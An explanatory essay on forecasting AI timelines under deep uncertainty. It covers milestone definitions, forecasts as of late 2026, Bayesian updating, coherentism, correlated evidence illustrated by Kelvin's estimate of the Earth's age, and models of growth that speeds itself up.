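# Forecasting AI timelines under deep uncertainty: how consistent worldviews lead to surprising forecasts, and how to check them

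## What an AI timeline forecast claims, and what makes the uncertainty deep

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers have made such estimates since the 1950s, but few decisions used to depend on them. Governments, companies and individual researchers now plan around them. As of late 2026, estimates range from 2027 to the end of the century, with well-informed people at both ends.

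Most of these forecasts come from a worldview, a connected set of assumptions (about computing power, research, the economy) that a forecaster uses to answer many questions at once. Consistent assumptions can still lead to a surprisingly early or late date. It is hard to tell whether such a date is a discovery or a mistake, and the consistency of the assumptions doesn't settle it.

### The shape of a forecast

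A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the years in which an event might happen, and usually assigns some to it never happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and is known for forecasting early dates, publishes his probability distribution. The philosopher Toby Ord describes one version of it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

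Kokotajlo's probability curve peaks in 2028, which makes that the single most likely year (the mode), but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. His median, the year by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. The peak comes before the median because the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late, so the curve has a long tail to the right. Ord divides the curve by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

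People who hear only a single year tend to miss all of this. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the group clarified in a note that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. Someone who thinks there is a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 also thinks there is a 73% chance that it won't have arrived by then. If it hasn't, that would count somewhat against the forecast but would hardly refute it.

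The distribution Ord describes is out of date, but it is still useful for learning the vocabulary. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that AI of essentially the same description would arrive before 2028. The older distribution had put that chance somewhere between 10% and 27%.

### Time until what?

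Every forecast date is for a particular milestone, and the milestones differ a good deal. The AI Futures Project ranks its milestones by capability. The lowest is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone used for Kokotajlo's curve, ranks above SAR. The highest is superintelligence, which the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

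Other forecasters use other terms. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the most common and the loosest. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses it to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Surveys of researchers have separate questions about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the full automation of labour, reached when machines can take over every occupation. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Ord's version is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

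Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for walking through it, but once the mist thickens around them, they cannot agree on when they entered it. He thinks the mist is already thickening, and mentions an article in *Nature* whose thesis was that existing systems qualify as AGI.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades. The clearest evidence comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the latest round gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2098. The two milestones sound nearly alike, and the researchers who ran the survey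 say they do not know why the 56-year gap is so large, although differences in definition and wording probably account for part of it.

The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, puts the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years.

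Forecasts can also differ in whether they date when AI could do a job or when it actually does it. Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, and even odds that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Medians do not strictly add, but a rough sum puts the second milestone in the mid-2040s. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says people also use "timelines" to mean the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or the time until everyone is dead.

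Even adjacent milestones may be far apart in time. The AI Futures Project treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research, which a superhuman researcher would finish quickly. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who forecast late dates usually dispute this step. They think an AI that excels at AI research would still have to wait for data from other fields, which someone can collect only as fast as the outside world allows. Two people can therefore agree on SAR in 2027 and differ by decades on TED-AI.

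### Model outputs, final forecasts and conditions

Many forecasters build a quantitative model, and readers can easily mistake its output for the forecasters' own opinion. The November post from the AI Futures Project reports the two separately. Its several methods for dating SAR give results ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, while the authors' overall view is that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters call this second kind of figure an all-things-considered forecast. To make one, they start from the models and adjust for whatever the models leave out, including the chance that the models contain mistakes (the authors warn that theirs may). The adjustment is a judgement, so two people can adjust the same model output differently.

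Forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's figures assume that governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI development by a substantial amount. Someone who agrees with every number in the post but thinks a serious pause is likely should therefore forecast later dates for the actual world.

The best-known figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* depends on a different kind of condition. The institute asked a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions), whether more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked for the year, assuming this happens. The median expert forecast was 2050, but the experts' median probability of it happening before 2100 was only 80%. Multiplying the two medians, which is a rough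 method, puts the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 closer to 40% than to 50%. Reports that quote "2050" alone therefore make the panel sound more confident than it is.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The table below also draws on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone submit forecasts and publishes a combined estimate for each question. The dates come from its list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Metaculus definition of AGI is demanding because it includes robotics, but that it leaves out work on long projects and original scientific insight. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

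| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above; the range covers several authors |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | More than half the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Supposing it happens before 2100 |
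| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Combined estimate of about 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Combined estimate of about 1,900 forecasters |
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Answers from December 2024, published September 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | 1,580 researchers, from a 10% response rate |
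| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | As above | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 | As above |
| Ord (Forethought) | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | One person's judgement; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

Each forecaster in the table predicts a different milestone, so the spread between 2027 and 2098 overstates how much they disagree. The forecasts were also made at different times. The AI Impacts respondents answered almost two years ago, and their date had moved earlier in each round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the places where AI Impacts found people to survey.

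Only the AI Futures Project's forecasts were made after 5 November 2026. On that day METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was running about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. That report was the largest influence on the November forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, who moved less, wrote on 18 November that the shift was in the right direction, but he kept the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

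These numbers rest on several kinds of evidence. The two panels and the Metaculus crowd report human judgements, which each respondent may have reached by any method. Sarma and colleagues discuss these alongside models based on computing power, which project how much of it companies will buy and what it will do for AI, and extrapolations of trends in measured performance. (Language models did the primary drafting of their review, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.) One such trend is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated rate of success. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's measurements of time horizons in coding to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. More recently the group has also used labour uplift, which is how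 many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, and Anthropic's own record of how much of its research AI carries out.

### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

The probability of an event that can happen only once is a degree of confidence. Someone who gives a 20% probability to AGI within three years should think 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Odds express the same information. A probability of 20% means one chance in favor for every four against, or odds of 1:4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts odds back to a probability.

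Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to update such a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to "early", meaning that some milestone arrives within three years, and 80% to "late". Then a report of a sharp acceleration in AI research appears. She thinks the probability of seeing such a report is 60% if early is true and 20% if late is true, since companies can have good years even when overall progress is slow. In a hundred imagined worlds that match her beliefs, 20 are early, and the report appears in 12 of them. The other 80 are late, and the report appears in 16 of them. Of the 28 worlds with a report, 12 are early, so her probability of early rises to about 43%.

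Odds make the sum shorter. The report is three times as likely on "early" as on "late", and this ratio is the Bayes factor. The rule is

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

which here gives 1:4 × 3 = 3:4, or 3/7, the same 43%.

The factor of 3 came from the forecaster's beliefs about how early and late worlds differ. A colleague who thinks such reports are equally common in both would apply the same arithmetic with a factor of 1 and stay at 20%. Tadepalli makes an argument of this form about the METR report. He accepts the report as evidence about the automation of AI research, but thinks it has no bearing on whether a superhuman AI researcher would lead quickly to TED-AI. That amounts to a Bayes factor of 1, so on his view someone who doubted that step before the report should doubt it just as much afterward.

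### Deep uncertainty

Disagreement over the factor itself is a sign of what decision researchers call deep uncertainty. The standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book on long-term policy by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the possible outcomes. The first two parts affect the dates people forecast, while the third matters more for deciding what to do about them.

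The uncertainty in a game of dice isn't deep. Nobody knows what the next throw of two dice will be, but everyone agrees on the model, which gives a one in six chance of a total of seven. A player who doubts this can throw the dice a few hundred times and count the sevens.

Weather forecasting is harder, because the atmosphere is only partly observed and no computer model reproduces it exactly. The uncertainty stays manageable because forecasts can be scored quickly and often. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained. Within a year she has hundreds of results, and if it rained on only half the days she gave a 70% chance, she can see the error and correct for it. This lets her learn how far to trust her probabilities even if she is wrong about much of the physics.

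Forecasters of transformative AI can't learn from repeated outcomes, because the event happens at most once, and by then the forecast is no longer useful. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They also found that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

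The choice of model alone can change a forecast by years. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the forecast date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. A significant part of the difference came from a new assumption that partly automating research would speed it up less. Eleven months later, METR's estimate of that speed-up was well above what the AI Futures Project had expected based on the rebuilt model.

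Outsiders often cannot inspect the evidence either. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach their conclusion, and the company then redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. To turn METR's report into a Bayes factor, a reader has to decide how far to trust its interpretation of the redacted data.

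Some planners conclude that the exact probabilities deserve little weight. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for AGI scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are, as military planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. Ord does use probabilities, but his distribution is very wide. He gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years and a one-in-ten chance that it is more than a century away. He thinks a sensible policymaker would conclude from this that Ord has no idea when it will happen. Ord calls that a pretty good summary, though he says it understates how much information the distribution contains.

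## Coherence, calibration and truth

A forecaster whose beliefs all fit together may think she can justify a narrower range of dates than Ord's. Whether she can depends on the sense in which they fit, because a forecast can have some of the following properties without the others.

- Probabilistic coherence means that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, she must give 70% to its not arriving by then, and at least 30% to AGI by 2035.
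- Mutual support is the property of a set of beliefs each of which makes the others more likely.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.
- Accuracy is how close the probabilities came to the outcomes. A common way to score it is to count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap between that number and the probability, and average over many forecasts. Lower scores are better.

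Three hypothetical weather forecasters work in a town where it rains on 50 days out of 100. Ana says 50% every day. Ben says 90% on half the days, and it rains on 45 of those 50. On the other half he says 10%, and it rains on five. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben is far more accurate. His Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09, and Ana's is 0.25. Cleo has the same instruments as Ben but reads them backwards, so she says 10% when he says 90%, and 90% when he says 10%. She is badly calibrated, and her score is 0.73.

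All three forecasters are coherent, since each gives the remaining probability to a dry day. A fourth forecaster who is certain of rain on every dry day and certain of no rain on every wet day is also coherent, but he is wrong every time. Someone who gives 92% to rain and 10% to no rain on Ben's wetter days is incoherent, because her probabilities add up to 102%, but she will still do much better than Cleo.

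### The betting argument for coherence

The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* illustrates it with someone who gives 51% to a statement and 51% to its denial. Suppose the statement is that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive before 2030:

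1. She pays 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if SAR arrives before 2030.
2. She pays 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't.
3. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she has spent $1.02 to get $1.

If her two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy both tickets from her instead.

The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to prove. Skyrms reads Ramsey's bettor as a dramatic device and the sure loss as a symptom of a fault in her opinions, which she would still have if she refused to bet. On this reading, she values the same thing at two prices. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, but she values them at $1.02 because the dollar was described to her in two parts.

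The bettor can win without knowing anything about AI, so the argument cannot help anyone choose a date. He cannot guarantee a profit against a person who gives 95% to SAR arriving before 2030 and 5% to its not doing so, or against a person who reverses those probabilities.

### Many incompatible stories fit together

Mutual support looks more promising, because it concerns what the beliefs are about. Some philosophers, called coherentists, hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 defined a set of beliefs as fitting together when each becomes more likely if all the others are true. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and paid a large sum into his bank the next day. None of these claims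 follows logically from the other two, but any two make the third more likely.

The standard objection to coherentism, called the isolation objection, is that whether beliefs support one another depends only on the beliefs, so it is unclear why their coherence should be evidence about the world. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could also be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. One forecaster may believe that AI research consists mostly of thinking, that AI already does much of it, and that a superhuman researcher would therefore soon build AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). Another may believe that research consists mostly of waiting for data, that AI speeds it up only a little, and that TED-AI is decades away. Both sets of beliefs are coherent, but at least one is wrong about TED-AI.

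Coherentists usually reply that observations are also part of the set and have a special standing in it. The psychologist and philosopher Paul Thagard, for instance, treats statements describing observations as somewhat acceptable on their own. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, gives a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptions do, and also counts unexplained anomalies against a set. These replies rule out many stories that merely fit together, but they also give up part of the original claim, since in most versions observations have some credibility that doesn't come from fitting with other beliefs.

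The reply works best where we have many observations, and we have few about TED-AI. Both forecasters can accept METR's report on Anthropic. The second only has to add, much as Tadepalli does, that the report has no bearing on how soon data from other fields will arrive.

### Why a better story can be less likely

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that mutual support can even count against a set of beliefs. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes them as saying that the more coherent set "is often less likely to be true" than the set it came from. People often make their beliefs fit together better by adding one that explains those they already had. But the new belief might be false, and the larger set is true only if every belief in it is true.

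This example uses invented numbers. Claim A is that AI companies' revenue will triple within two years, and claim B is that hiring of junior programmers will halve in the same period. Claim C is that AI will by then do most software work unaided, which would help cause both changes. The table sorts 100 equally likely imagined worlds by which claims are true.

| | C true | C false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 15 | 10 |
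| Only A true | 2 | 18 |
| Only B true | 2 | 18 |
| Neither true | 1 | 34 |

Of 100 possible worlds, A is true in 45 and B in 45. Each claim makes the other slightly more likely. A is true in 25 of the 45 worlds where B is true, or 56%, and in 15 of the 17 worlds where B and C are both true, or 88%. C is true in 20% of all worlds, but in 60% of those where A and B are both true. Yet adding C lowers the joint probability from 0.25 to 0.15, because A and B are both true in 25 worlds and all three claims are true in only 15.

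Adding a third claim to A and B cannot make the story more probable, because every world where all three claims are true is also one where A and B are true. People who judge the fuller story to be more likely are committing the conjunction fallacy.

Klein and Warfield's arithmetic is right, but it leaves out why someone might have added the extra belief. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson pointed this out in 2002, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an example. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. The two reports fit badly, so one might suspect that somebody is mistaken. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how Jane and Carl could both be right.

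Suppose that after hearing Jane and Carl, a listener gives a 20% chance to Tweety being a flightless bird and a 10% chance to Tweety being a penguin. Rick's report that Tweety is a penguin is 21 times as likely if it is true as if it is false, so it raises the odds of a penguin from 1:9 to 21:9, or 70%. Since penguins are flightless birds, there is now a 70% chance that all three statements are true, up from 20% for the original two, because Rick's report added new evidence. Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, likewise accepts Klein and Warfield's result for probabilities that ignore the evidence, but argues that it does not damage BonJour's theory.

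It therefore matters why a forecaster added claim C. If she added it because somebody measured how much software work AI does unaided, her whole picture may have become more likely. If she added it because it explained A and B well, she has no new evidence and is now committed to a picture with a 15% chance of being true. C may still be a reasonable guess given A and B, but its fit with them is not a further reason to believe all three.

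### When agreement is evidence

Lewis's example of useful agreement was a group of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Any one of them might be lying, but with so many possible false stories, liars would be unlikely to all tell the same one.

Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, gives the usual definition of independence. Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, learning that one asserted it doesn't change how likely the other is to assert it. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two sources each give the right answer 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Each source is then four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, so one report that it is true moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. If the sources are independent, a second such report multiplies the odds by four again,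 to 16:1, or about 94%.

If the second source copied the first, it would have said the same thing whether or not the first report was true, so its report has a Bayes factor of 1 and the probability stays at 80%. A second source that copies half the time and investigates half the time would agree with a true first report 90% of the time and with a false one 60% of the time. Its agreement has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and raises the probability to 86%. Ten equally reliable, independent sources that all agreed would give odds of about a million to one, while ten that all copied the same source would still give 80%.

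Agreement among independent sources is evidence only if the sources are each somewhat reliable. Huemer and Olsson both proved this for the standard definition of independence, although BonJour had once argued that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility from nothing. A worthless report has a Bayes factor of 1, so multiplying the factors of several such reports still gives 1. Huemer later decided that the definition of independence in his proof was too strict, though most of the field still uses it.

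Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that better agreement among claims doesn't always mean a higher chance of truth, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. They constructed two sets of three claims, and the one more likely to be true depends on how reliable the sources are. Any measure that ranks sets by how well their contents fit must therefore rank these two sets wrongly at some level of reliability.

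Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 using the simplest possible agreement, in which two witnesses say the same thing. Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect for a crime in a town with 100 suspects, and two others do so in a town with only two suspects. The agreement is much more striking in the first town. Each witness either saw the crime and tells the truth, or picks a suspect at random. If each witness has a 20% chance of having seen the crime, the named suspect is guilty with probability 87% in the first town and 69% in the second. If the chance is only 5%, the named suspect is less likely to be guilty in the first town (28%) than in the second (55%).

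So agreement alone does not show how much weight it deserves, though it can still be useful as a rough guide. In computer simulations reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the set of claims that fit together better was also the more probable one in most cases, on nearly every established measure of fit. Olsson adds that a lack of fit is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

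### Forecasts that share their data

The AI Futures Project used several methods to date SAR and got fairly similar dates, but the methods are only as independent as the evidence behind them. Two of the group's sources, METR's report and the record of AI's share in research, rest on data from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic had an unusual year, or if the company and its visitors both overrate what its AI contributes, both sources will mislead in the same direction.

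Benchmarks create the same problem. Suppose one forecaster extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches month-long projects, and another puts the same time horizons into a detailed model of AI research. Their calculations may be very different, but both dates will be too early if, on ordinary, messy work, AI can manage tasks only a quarter as long as METR's time horizons indicate. If the horizon doubles every four months, the first forecaster's date will be two doublings, or eight months, too early. The size of the second forecaster's error depends on her model, and the two dates may still agree.

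Using different formulas does little to make two methods independent if they share data. They are independent only to the extent that one could be wrong without the other being wrong too. A forecaster can check this by listing each method's inputs and working out how each date would change if a shared input were off by, say, a factor of two. Five methods that rely on one set of measurements deserve much less confidence than five separate investigations, although sharing data doesn't make their forecasts false. Similarly, if a source is 80% reliable, a copy of its report leaves the claim at 80%.

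### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Sources that have little in common can also agree and be wrong. The physicist Lord Kelvin spent much of the second half of the nineteenth century arguing that the Earth was far younger than geologists supposed. Many geologists at the time set no limit on its age. According to *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), when Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history might have lasted 10 billion years, Ramsay said yes.

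Kelvin's calculation in Thomson's *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) started from the fact that mines get hotter with depth. He assumed that the Earth had once been molten, had solidified at a uniform temperature, and had since cooled by conduction alone, as a solid ball does. At first only a thin skin cools, so the temperature rises steeply just below the surface. As the skin thickens, the rise becomes gentler, and its steepness therefore dates the start of the cooling:

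age = (starting temperature)² ÷ (π × diffusivity × gradient²)

The gradient is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and the diffusivity measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used a starting temperature of 7,000°F and a gradient of one degree every 50 feet. With a diffusivity of about 400 square feet a year, the formula gives his figure of 98 million years. To allow for how little anyone knew about hot rock, he set limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

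Kelvin also estimated the age of the Sun. Gravity was the only large enough source of energy he could think of, and it would have heated the Sun's material as it fell together. Dividing that energy by the rate at which the Sun gives off heat gave an age of at most about 100 million years. He allowed for one exception, "sources now unknown to us", according to an extract from Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth*.

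The two calculations used different measurements and different physics, and according to American Scientist, their agreement undoubtedly made Kelvin more confident. The agreement became closer in 1893, when the American geologist Clarence King put new measurements of melting rock into the cooling calculation and got 24 million years, against 15 or 20 million for the Sun. Kelvin's 1895 article, which appears in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, ends by quoting King with approval. King thought that the "concordance of results" strengthened the physicists' case and put the burden of proof on anyone who argued for a much older Earth. His better data had made the cooling estimate more precise within the same model but moved it further from the Earth's true age.

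Other estimates seemed to confirm Kelvin's. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, counts perhaps twenty people who made their own calculations between 1870 and 1900, using many different methods and getting remarkably similar results. The usual geological method was to divide the total thickness of the sedimentary rocks by the rate at which sediment builds up, but nobody knew that rate well. For 100,000 feet of rock, for instance, a rate of one foot in 1,000 years gives 100 million years, and one foot in 5,000 years gives 500 million. Burchfield found that investigators tended to choose assumptions that brought them within Kelvin's range, because his arguments had convinced them that such an answer was reasonable. To that extent, their agreement added little support for his estimate.

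Geology and biology also supplied evidence against Kelvin, particularly as his estimates of the Earth's age shrank. Archibald Geikie, a leading British geologist, complained in *Geological Time* that geologists had accepted 100 million years, only for physicists to keep cutting the figure. In his textbook, he estimated that probably not much less than 100 million years had passed since the earliest life (Geikie 1902). In 1896 the zoologist Edward Poulton pointed out that even the oldest known fossils were of highly developed animals, so evolution must have begun long before those fossils formed. By BonJour's standard these were unexplained anomalies, and Kelvin's physics was so coherent partly because he left them out. American Scientist notes, however, that the geologists' own estimates were often further from the truth than his.

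John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, challenged the calculation in the journal *Nature* in 1895. He did not dispute the mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as through rock at the surface. If heat travels more easily deep down, the interior can keep supplying heat to the surface, and the gradient stays steep for much longer. Burchfield reports that raising the conductivity of the interior to ten times that of the crust multiplied Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age by 56. Perry also considered a solid crust 50 kilometres thick over a churning fluid that carries heat upward. Such an Earth could be any age up to two or three billion years and still match the temperatures in the mines.

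Perry said that Kelvin had no right to set a maximum age as long as other conditions inside the Earth were possible. He didn't claim to know what the interior was like. Kelvin replied with laboratory tests in which hot rock conducted heat no better than cool rock, and often worse. The results countered Perry's suggestion that rock conducts better when hot, but not his point about a churning interior. Kelvin thought he had already ruled out churning, because the tides showed the Earth to be as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over a day and still flow over millions of years.

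In a letter to Perry, Kelvin conceded that underground heat alone might allow the Earth to be as much as 4 billion years old. But he insisted that the Sun still limited its age to several tens of millions of years. He had treated the two calculations as supporting each other, and when one came into doubt, he relied on the other alone.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and both calculations were wrong. Both assumed that no unknown source of energy existed, which made the Sun calculation wrong because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion. The Earth calculation was wrong because it assumed a solid interior that could not churn, the mistake Perry had found. Radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, is popularly blamed instead, but an article in American Scientist shows that including it would not have changed Kelvin's answer much. In 100 million years conduction can draw heat from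 only the outermost 100 kilometres or so, and radioactivity produces too little heat there to make much difference. Kelvin's measurements weren't to blame either, because modern values in the same formula still give between 24 and 96 million years.

Kelvin's two results therefore agreed although they were wrong for different reasons. Even when two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time agree on a claim that started at 50%, they are wrong about 6% of the time. The agreement was also weaker than it looked, at least in 1862, because Kelvin's range for the Earth, 20 to 400 million years, was so wide that it was almost certain to include his limit for the Sun, near 100 million. Someone who had listed what the two calculations shared would have found the assumption about energy, and might have doubted Kelvin's age for the Sun. To find the error about the Earth, they would have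 had to ask, as Perry did, whether its interior needed to be solid.

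## How consistency forces a surprising forecast

John Perry accepted Kelvin's mathematics, so the only way he could escape Kelvin's age for the Earth was to deny an assumption, the solid interior. People who forecast AI often face the same choice. Suppose a forecaster believes three things:

- AI can now manage coding tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.
- The length of task it can manage will keep doubling every four months.
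- Once it can manage tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, an AI company could replace its human researchers with it.

Eight doublings take 32 months and turn eight hours into 2,048. She must either expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) within three years, however absurd that sounds to her, or give up at least one of her three beliefs.

Writers on AI sometimes put this choice to their readers. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI risk needs urgent investigation and asks anyone who disagrees "which premise(s) do you reject?" A reader can reasonably answer "none of them". If she gives each of three independent premises an 80% probability, she thinks each is probably true, but her probability that all three are true is only 51%. With ten such premises, it would be 11%.

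When premises entail a conclusion, a person's doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. Someone who gives SAR within three years a 5% chance has 95 percentage points of doubt to account for. Giving each of the three beliefs 90% would account for at most 30 of them. To account for all 95, she must hold at least one belief at about 68% or lower.

Logic rules out only one combination, accepting all three beliefs while denying the date, so it doesn't show which belief to reject. That choice depends on how probable each belief was to begin with and how strong the evidence against the date is. In an invented example, two forecasters think SAR will arrive within three years only if all three beliefs are true. Both then see evidence that is 20 times as likely if the early date is wrong as if it is right.

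| | Forecaster with three fairly firm beliefs | Forecaster with one weak belief |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before the evidence | 90%, 90%, 90% | 99%, 99%, 60% |
| Early date before the evidence | 73% | 59% |
| Beliefs after the evidence | 67%, 67%, 67% | 98%, 98%, 9% |
| Early date after the evidence | 12% | 7% |

Both forecasters end up doubting the date. The one with a single weak belief now thinks that belief is almost certainly false and has hardly changed her mind about the others. The other can't tell which of her beliefs is wrong, and still thinks each is more likely true than false.

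The forecaster needs a reason for the factor of 20. A date may seem absurd to her because many similar predictions have failed, which is evidence against the date. It may also seem absurd only because she has never met anyone who believes it, which is much weaker evidence, especially if the people she knows have never looked into the question.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The most dramatic conclusions come from models in which growth speeds up growth. Economists usually describe an economy by its growth rate, and for the world as a whole this has been around 3% a year in recent decades. At a constant rate the economy doubles every 23 years or so. Some models instead make the rate rise as the economy gets larger:

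dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the rate rises with output, so each doubling is quicker than the last. With b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, and the total stays below 40 years however many doublings there are.

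The general result follows from looking at Y^(−b), which gets smaller as output grows. In this equation it falls at a constant rate, ab, from a starting value of Y0^(−b), where Y0 is today's output. It reaches zero, which means that output is infinite, at

t = 1/(abY0^b)

Since aY0^b is today's growth rate, the time left is 1 divided by the product of b and today's growth rate. The table gives this time in years.

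| b | Growth starts at 3% a year | Growth starts at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 333 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 133 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 10 |
| 1 | 33 | 5 |

No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. Economists who take it seriously are interested in the growth it predicts before then. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time to that date has passed, so an economy that starts at 3% with b = 0.5 would be growing at 30% a year after 60 years. Tom Davidson uses 30% as his threshold for "explosive" growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

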